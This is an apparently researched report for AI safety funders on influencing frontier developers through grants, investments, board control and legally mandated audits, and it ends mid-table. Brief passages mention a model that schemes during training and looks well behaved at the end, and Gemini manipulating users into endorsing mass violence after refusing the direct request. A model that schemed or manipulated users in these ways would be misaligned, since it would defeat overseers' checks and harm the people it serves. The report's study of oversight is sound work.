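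Some defenders of the grant point instead to OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote to alignment, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Computing power for training was growing roughly 4.2-fold a year at the time, and at that rate the promised amount would equal less than 0.1% of the company's total after four years. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to use it. Nobody has shown that Karnofsky's time on the board led to the promise.

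### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

A funder that gains influence over a developer may still do harm if its money helps the developer build dangerous technology sooner. Critics have raised this objection to the OpenAI grant for years, mostly in online discussions among people interested in AI safety. Most of them had no inside knowledge, and one admitted to missing many of the details. The most detailed reply came from someone on the funder's side who had also been a director of Vicarious, another AI company, and who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky.

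The critics generally argue that without the grant OpenAI would have had less money or accepted worse terms from someone else, not that it would have collapsed. They also doubt that OpenAI would have given up a board seat if it could have raised the money on better terms. The defender answered that young organisations routinely give seats to major funders, and that Sam Altman had treated the grant more as an invitation to join in than as a sale. The defender thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit company and raised money from investors somewhat earlier, and that other early donors might have given more. The defender also hoped that the grant had slowed OpenAI down.

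Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that the nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018. At that rate, the $30 million grant would have paid for about seven months of work. Without the grant or a replacement, OpenAI would have had to cut its spending or find investors about seven months sooner. The grant could have mattered more if those months included an experiment that helped persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion in 2019, and if OpenAI could not have raised $30 million elsewhere to finish that experiment.

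The grant may have had a larger effect through people than through money. It looked like an endorsement, which may have encouraged people who worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI. One defender of the grant guessed that such people had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years, although the grant was not the reason most of them worked there. The defender still considered the grant one of Open Philanthropy's best because of the influence it brought.

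The two sides also disagree about how to weigh speed against safety. One defender argued that if the grant had made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, it would have been an excellent trade. A critic replied that a 0.1% speed-up might outweigh the same gain. These figures were all hypothetical, and nobody has good estimates.

Karnofsky has defended the grant in similar terms. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but that other considerations matter too. He thought OpenAI took the risks of advanced AI more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also stressed that the grant had bought a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

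If OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, the grant did little to speed up the company, which helps the grant's defenders, but it also gave Open Philanthropy little leverage. Karnofsky's influence would then have depended on the goodwill of OpenAI's leaders and his ability to persuade them. Such influence can be real, but it is likely to be weakest when a funder and a developer disagree about something important.

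### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

Karnofsky had left the board by November 2023, when it tried to use its strongest power. The six directors were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors: Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They fully controlled the for-profit company through the nonprofit. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but had no vote on who ran it.

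On 17 November the board dismissed Altman in a video call and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman resigned in protest. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that some directors thought Altman was commercialising products too quickly and telling them too little; for example, they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Safety was apparently one reason for the dismissal, but personal tensions may have contributed.

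Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice of Altman's removal. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for his return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. An OpenAI executive told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

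The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had helped to remove him, signed it and expressed regret. On 22 November the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave. Microsoft also gained the right to appoint a board observer.

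The directors lost because 91% of the staff were prepared to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The crisis could also have made many employees' financial stakes in the for-profit company worthless. Directors' power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker if the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company elsewhere.

The directors' secrecy probably made their position worse. Former directors testified in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them, as QOSHE's *Harvard Law* (2026) reports, but staff had to choose a side in 2023 without that testimony. Consulting investors and senior staff first might have won the board some support, though it would also have given Altman time to organise against it. In a similar dispute, a board might explain itself more easily by citing an outside auditor's findings, though no AI company's board is publicly known to have tried this.

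### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has gone further as an investor than any other private individual concerned about AI risk. He was an early supporter and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. By 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. He told Semafor that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care".

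Displacement works best when a company will raise the same amount whoever invests, because each dollar from Tallinn then replaces one from an ordinary investor. The company grows no faster, but one of its owners now cares about safety and may spend his profits on it. But if the company accepts his money in addition to everyone else's, it can buy more computing power and hire more researchers. The investors he displaces may also put their money into a competitor. Tallinn saw a version of this problem when Anthropic was founded. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he worried that another developer would intensify the race.

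Rather than take a seat on Anthropic's board himself, Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his concerns. He told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk. Staying off the board left him freer to criticise the industry in public but gave him less power inside the company.

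In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking developers to pause their most advanced work for six months. Anthropic did not sign it, and co-founder Jack Clark said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer he had seen, and noted that it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he doubted that even careful companies could keep AI under control while racing each other, and he now wanted governments to limit the computing power used for training.

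By April 2026 Tallinn was somewhat more hopeful, because Anthropic had delayed the general release of its powerful Mythos model. He called this the first serious counterexample to his view that companies will not restrain themselves. When Manifold's host asked whether he had helped cause the delay, he said he had not done so directly. He said that each stakeholder had less say as Anthropic grew, and that decisions now came so fast that they were hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He did not think he could make any of the companies do something it did not want to do.

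Tallinn's experience is relevant to other funders because few of them will have his advantages. He invested very early and knew the founders personally, yet five years later he did not claim credit for the decision at Anthropic that he most admired. His early support may still have shaped the company's culture in ways he could not identify, but this is as hard to check as the effect of Karnofsky's board seat.

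The financial results are easier to see. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* relays a CNBC report that Tallinn did not expect to make money from Anthropic. His potential gains now run into tens of billions of dollars by some estimates, although the size of his stake is not public. Tallinn has described his general policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three arguments for it:

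- Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so a company like Anthropic would have found other investors, perhaps on better terms.
- He can give away more when he has more.
- His investments gain most if AI advances quickly, which is also when the world most needs money for safety.

The policy has weaknesses, some of which Tallinn acknowledges. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI had arrived before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, much of his fortune would have become available too late to help. Investing also signals approval. At least one person turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for that reason, and because he feared that a stake would bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn replies that he cannot see that the world would obviously have been better if he had refused too. He has also said that people working on AI risk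 can usually be more confident that they will have an effect than that the effect will be good.

### Foundations with small stakes in Anthropic

The Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together invested $5 million in Anthropic in 2024, too little to give them real voting power. They mainly wanted to show what responsible investment in AI might look like and to talk to the company. According to ImpactAlpha, the Omidyar Network has praised Anthropic's openness about its models and their expected effects on the economy.

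In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, one of the investors, called this "our investment thesis in action". Anthropic held its position under heavy government pressure, but neither the company nor its investors have shown that the foundations influenced the decision. Anthropic had its own commercial reasons for wanting to be known as the most trustworthy developer.

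Days before the Pentagon's final deadline, Anthropic had also relaxed its safety framework, citing governments' greater emphasis on competitiveness and economic growth. Rey Ramsey of the Nathan Cummings Foundation told ImpactAlpha that all AI companies face complex choices and that the foundation stood by Anthropic. If the investors count Anthropic's refusal as a success for their approach, they should also count the weaker framework against it. The foundations may have objected in private, but their public approval was useful to a company about to sell shares.

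### A foundation that controls the company

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the original OpenAI, has far more formal power than any of these funders. After a restructuring in October 2025, it owned 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at $130 billion. It appoints every company director and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit, when they decide safety and security questions.

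OpenAI accepted some of these terms under outside pressure. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. Fried and Reiter recount that the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, insisted that it keep control and that safety come before profit. By contrast, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing the cap on investors' profits, and OpenAI removed it.

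Both interventions changed OpenAI in ways that outsiders can trace, as did the revolt of 2023. The table sets them beside Open Philanthropy's grant.

| Who applied pressure | What they could withhold | What changed at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and Microsoft, 2023 | Their labour and Microsoft's cooperation | Altman returned and most directors left |
| SoftBank, 2024 to 2025 | New funding | OpenAI removed the profit cap |
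| Attorneys general, 2025 | Legal approval of the restructuring | The nonprofit kept control, and safety took priority over profit |
| Open Philanthropy, from 2017 | $10 million a year | No specific change is public |

In each of the first three rows, someone could withhold something OpenAI badly needed. A philanthropist could copy the wording of SoftBank's condition but could not match the amount of money that depended on it.

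The Foundation's power depends on whether its directors are willing to use it against the company. Seven of the eight, including Altman, the company's chief executive, also vote on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The eighth, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The attorneys general required the committee's chair to come from outside the company's board, but at least two of its other members, D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone, are company directors.

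Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, which Tallinn found hard to follow from outside. But they may also have to review decisions they approved in their other role. If the company's directors decide to release a model, the Foundation has few people left who can review that decision independently.

The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest. Its endowment is a single stake in OpenAI, and it has promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and helping society withstand the effects of AI. Suppose delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%. At the 2025 valuation, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion it pledged to give away over a year. Its directors could reasonably believe that this money would save many lives, so even unselfish directors would have a reason to avoid the delay.

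The nonprofit's earlier history is also a warning. Beaty reports that the nonprofit's listed expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its business into the for-profit company. An accounting professor cautioned Beaty that tax filings are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission, since much of that work now took place in the company. Still, the nonprofit had legal control but had become very small beside the business it was supposed to supervise.

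### When control backfires

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, argue that directors with a public mission may overreach, as well as being too weak to resist investors, which is the usual worry. They use the term "mission guardians" for people who can override investors and whom investors cannot replace. Because guardians answer to nobody and have no financial reason to pursue the mission well, they may harm both the investors and the mission.

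Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream company. In 2000, Unilever bought it and agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel, against the board's wishes.

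Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors endangered the investors' money by dismissing Altman, but he got his job back and most of them lost theirs. Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter describe as reportedly among the most safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

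The argument is a useful warning, but it rests on two cases, and one of them is about an ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. The claim about OpenAI is hard to check, because Murati and Sutskever might have left anyway, and nobody knows how the company would have behaved if the board had never challenged Altman. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors settled their disagreements with Unilever in private for about 20 years. They may have won some of them, which a count of public disasters would miss.

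A safety funder also has different priorities from an investor. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission might be doing their job. For the funder, the important finding is that a failed attempt to use control can leave a company with fewer cautious people in charge. The funder should therefore prefer powers that a board can use in small steps, such as requiring another test or a two-week delay, to a single power usable only in a crisis.

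Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic was less likely to suffer such a crisis because a large enough majority of its stockholders could abolish the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it had chosen. They called this power a "kill switch". It protects investors, but the trustees may hesitate to make a costly decision if they know investors can remove them for it.

Anthropic's structure has changed since their paper came out in May 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, describes the founders' majority of the general vote and a new class of shares that lets other employees vote on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A funder who hopes to influence Anthropic through the trustees therefore also needs the support of the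 founders and employees, whose decisions the trustees are supposed to check.

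## Audits required by law

So far, outsiders have reviewed the leading AI developers almost entirely with the developers' consent. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but the promise is voluntary. A law can make audits compulsory, but it may still let the developer choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. A funder would then have less reason to pay for audits and more reason to care who does them and who checks them.

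### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. Similar provisions were dropped from the earlier California and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0.

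The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The best-known developers almost certainly meet both conditions, but a start-up with an equally powerful model and few customers would fall below the revenue threshold.

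Each of these companies must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, such as its danger thresholds, the security of its models' weights and the risks from models that only its staff use. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, it must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed the framework and met the law's disclosure rules. The audit does not assess whether the framework is adequate, since the law sets no maximum level of risk.

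Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The law's definitions do not include "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would. The answer could decide whether a firm like Accenture may audit Anthropic. A company that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year.

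The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit provisions do not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models, so an auditor could find it hard to detect staff ignoring procedures that are in order on paper.

The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy, and the audit provisions give them no right to the full one. This gap is surprising because these officials would have to act on a bad report.

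Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Violators face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic takes in $3 million in under half an hour, so the fine itself is unlikely to worry a leading developer, although a public lawsuit over a missing safety audit might.

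### The European Code of Practice

European law requires outside testing of models but not outside audits of companies. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign, and companies that don't sign must satisfy the European Commission by other means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, these fines could be far larger than the penalties in Illinois.

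The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to appoint qualified independent evaluators, in addition to running their own tests. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research notes. A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

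The comparison with an earlier model is reasonable for a minor update, but the developer is the one who makes it. The other exception depends on how many evaluators there are. In a field of a few dozen organisations, a developer could search honestly and find every qualified evaluator busy. A donor who pays to train more evaluators makes this exception harder to use, without a change to the Code.

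### California and the federal bills

California has passed laws to regulate auditors but does not yet require audits of advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither requires developers to be audited. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts audits needed to comply with state law must register with the state by January 2029. Auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months. SB 813 lets the state offer auditors an additional, voluntary credential.

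Developers do have some reason to volunteer, because an audit can help limit their legal liability. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was writing its own standards before national and international ones were ready. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing credentialed auditors inside the leading developers. One other California law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

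The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require two kinds of examination. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, a requirement worded almost the same as the one in the Illinois law. The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the company had kept its promises.

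The July bill is stronger than the Illinois law in several ways. It would give auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents. The licensed verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier another week to judge whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

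None of this is law. The July version of the bill would have stopped states from adding new audit duties. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two rivals to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

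| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must be examined? | Who picks the examiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for companies that signed | Developers of the most powerful models, with two exceptions | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in January 2028 | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | The developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory by January 2029 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Whoever wants the audit |
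| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Large developers yearly; the largest continuously | The developer, from a licensed list for continuous assessment |

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has already tried compulsory AI audits, on a much less dangerous technology. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use certain software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

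impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, however, and an employer that publishes a poor ratio doesn't have to change anything.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. Almost all the published ratios were above 0.8.

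The students could not tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the city's rules define this narrowly. If a recruiter considers the software's score but gives it no more weight than other factors, the employer can conclude that it needs no audit. It does not have to publish that conclusion or defend it to anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that the employer broke the law, used no such software or decided that the law did not apply.

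Employers also had good reasons to interpret the law in their own favour. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500, while publishing a poor ratio could give evidence to an applicant suing for discrimination. These incentives may also explain why the published ratios looked so good, since an employer with a bad result could stop using the software, find a reason why the law did not apply, or not publish.

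The city did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department responsible relied mostly on complaints. It had received two in about two years, which is unsurprising since few applicants know what software rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about the subject, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

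Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems because its thresholds are numerical and cover so few companies that anyone could notice a missing report. But the developer has similar discretion over the content of the audit, because it writes the framework it will have to follow, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. New York's experience also suggests that officials need the expertise to recognise a bad audit and a budget to look for missing ones without waiting for a complaint.

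### Licensed private verifiers

Under the most popular proposal for a permanent system, the government would say what result it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this "regulatory markets". Developers would have to hire one of these verifiers, which would compete with each other. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them.

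Supporters argue that legislators cannot write good technical rules for AI and that any rules they wrote would soon be out of date. They say private verifiers know the technology better than an agency does, and that competition should push verifiers to improve their methods. Fathom, which promotes this model, adds that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that does poor work.

LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, which creates the same conflict of interest as any audit paid for by the company being audited. A developer could choose a lenient verifier, and there are so few large developers that a strict verifier could be ruined by losing even one as a client. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to confirm that each verifier is independent of the AI industry, even though all of the verifier's customers would come from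 that industry.

The standard in the July bill gives verifiers plenty of room to be lenient. A developer's precautions are adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both, so a developer could look for one that is optimistic about the benefits. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits after a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection would encourage cautious organisations to enter the market, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing the licence.

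That threat works only if someone finds the careless work before a disaster exposes it. The bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, like the surprise re-checks in Gujarat. It does not require a different verifier to do the assessment, although an honest re-check would need one. The department would also need expert staff, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July bill, argues that the text does little to set up the office in charge.

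A simple amendment would address much of the objection. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The developer would pay a standard fee, and the regulator would assign a verifier from the licensed list. This would keep private expertise and prevent the developer from choosing its own verifier, though verifiers would then have less reason to compete on quality. The regulator could restore some of that incentive by giving more work to verifiers whose findings held up in re-checks.

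### Compulsory insurance

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance, so that every large developer has an insurer with a reason to want an honest inspection. A developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would eventually lose its own money.

A fair premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, is the yearly chance of a disaster multiplied by the loss. Car insurers estimate that chance from millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable data for an AI catastrophe. The table shows the fair premium for a disaster that would cost $100 billion, at three hypothetical yearly probabilities, and the chance that the insurer would see no disaster in ten years.

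| Yearly chance of disaster | Fair yearly premium | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 99.9% |

The premiums differ a hundredfold, but in every row the insurer would probably go ten years without a claim, so it would learn very little from experience. An optimistic insurer could charge $10 million when the right price was $1 billion, win all the customers and still have a 90% chance of seeming prudent a decade later. Developers would then shop for lenient insurers instead of lenient auditors.

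Insurers also can't lose more money than they have. An insurer with $5 billion in capital has a financial interest in only a twentieth of a $100 billion loss. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance, share the cost of a larger accident among themselves and have their total liability capped. This ensures some compensation, but the public carries the risk above the cap. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that courts could add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger, uninsurable one. Insurers would then have claims to learn from, provided that smaller accidents happened before a catastrophic one.

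Compulsory insurance looks more useful for serious but fairly common harms, such as AI agents breaking into another company's systems, because insurers could soon collect enough claims data to price them. For rare catastrophes, an insurer would have to rely on expert judgement about the developer's safeguards. That would require much the same inspection as an audit, and much the same scarce people to do it.

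### What a mandate leaves unfunded

From 2028, a grant for a compliance audit of a developer covered by the Illinois law would mostly save the company money it would have to spend anyway. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, a donor who paid for five moderately thorough audits would save some of the world's richest companies at least $5 million a year and might get no extra scrutiny. The donor could do more by funding work that the law depends on but does not pay for.

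Standards are the most urgent need. The Illinois General Assembly told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety still has no detailed ones. Companies have a head start in writing them, because the signatories to the White House accord are to meet regularly to establish standards (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). A donor could pay independent experts to draft an alternative, with worked examples of what counts as a material breach, before auditors start copying whatever the first large developer accepts.

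Auditors also need qualified staff. Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with specialists in advanced AI safety, many of whom work for the developers. The first audits under the law are 13 months away. Training takes longer than a single audit, and a firm that pays for it may lose the trainee to a developer offering a higher salary. Donors could fund fellowships that place accountants with technical evaluators and teach engineers how to examine company records.

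The cheaper way to re-check audits is to use the published reports, which anyone can read. A small team could compare what each auditor tested, how much the company removed from the report and whether some auditors never find a breach. The New York study got useful results using students and public websites. Repeating an auditor's tests would cost more but reveal far more. The Illinois law gives a second team no access, so a donor could fund repeat tests only if the developer agreed or legislators amended the law.

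Some work will never attract a paying client. The Illinois law does not require the developers it covers to pay anyone to assess whether their own thresholds are too weak. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders review how a model behaved during training, including the warning signs the developer saw and how it responded, because a model might scheme partway through training and look well behaved by the end. MINT Research reports that Apollo doubts it could sell these reviews to developers as help with fixing their models. Developers already look hard for faults that hurt their products, and they have the least reason to invite outsiders to look for other faults.

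## Deciding where a given sum should go

It is safer for a funder to identify the developer's decision it wants to influence before choosing what to fund. A funder who starts with a method, such as a board seat or a grant to a respected evaluator, may never ask whether that method could change anything at the company.

### Seven questions to ask in order

1. Which decision should change? "Making AI safer" is too vague to fund. A useful answer names a decision, such as whether a company lets its own staff use a new model before outsiders have tested it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. A funder who agrees should pay for earlier testing.
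2. Who can change it? An engineering team can repair a filter, but usually only executives, directors or a government can hold back a model. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concerns about cyberattacks, as Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. No auditor has visibly stopped a release, so a funder who wants to delay dangerous ones may get further by paying for evidence that officials can use.
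3. Does the developer lack information, or a reason to act? The research nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request made directly. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI, so it has an interest in this account, but the case looks like one in which the developer mainly lacked information. If managers already know about a problem and fixing it would cost them sales, another report to them will probably achieve little.
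4. Can someone else replace the funder? A developer with other willing investors can refuse any condition. An evaluator may also have other donors, and if one of them would have covered its budget, a new grant mostly frees that donor's money. The funder can ask each organisation what it will do if the answer is no.
5. Will an auditor get access and be free to publish? The funder should see signed terms before it pays for work that depends on them. If the developer refuses workable terms, the money can go to tests of public products or to research on audit methods.
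6. What would happen anyway? A grant for an audit that a company has already promised, or that Illinois will soon require, would mostly save the company money.
7. What harm could the money do? It could speed up a developer or give the public false confidence. An auditor that holds a developer's secrets could also lose them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a large amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data, without success. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A grant that pays for deep access should pay for security too.

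Two of the answers largely settle the route: whether the developer knows about the problem, and whether it needs the funder's money.

| | Developer needs the money | Developer has plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the problem | Pay for an outside test and for the repairs | Pay for an independent audit |
| Knows, but has little reason to act | Attach conditions and pay in instalments | Pay for evidence aimed at people with power over the company |

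A rich company that has decided not to fix a known problem is the hardest case. The audiences for the evidence include regulators, customers and insurers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage expects large businesses to demand audits before they rely on a model for critical work, and insurers to do so before they write a policy. Few seem to have done so yet, so a funder who chooses this option is betting that they will.

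### A formula for comparing options

When several options remain, a simple formula helps to compare them:

net value = *H* × *C* × (1 − *A*) × *V* − *S*

- *H* is the chance of a hearing, meaning that the people who control the decision seriously consider the funder's request or the auditor's findings. For an audit, it includes the chance that the auditor gets enough access to learn something useful.
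- *C* is the chance that those people make the change, if there is a hearing.
- *A* is the chance that they would have made the same change without the funder's money.
- *V* is the value of the change, measured as the most the funder would pay if it could simply buy it.
- *S* is the expected cost of side effects, in the same units as *V*.

The funder then subtracts what the option costs. A grant costs its full amount, while shares cost much less in the long run because the funder can sell them later.

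Past cases give a rough idea of *C*, which seems to fall steeply as the change becomes more burdensome for the developer. OpenAI could carry out METR's urgent recommendations about its gpt-oss tests within weeks, and it adopted most of them. The large investor that Dimson and colleagues studied succeeded in 18% of its attempts, and no developer is publicly known to have delayed a release because of an auditor's finding. There is much less evidence about *A*, and estimates of *V* and *S* depend on how dangerous the funder thinks AI is.

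The table applies the formula to $10 million. The change is the same in every column. The developer lets outsiders test each new model, and fixes serious flaws, before its staff use the model widely. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| | Leading developer: buy shares | Leading developer: fund an audit | Small developer: conditional grant | Small developer: fund audits |
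|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H*, chance of a hearing | 10% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| *C*, chance of a change after a hearing | 2% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| *A*, chance it would have happened anyway | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
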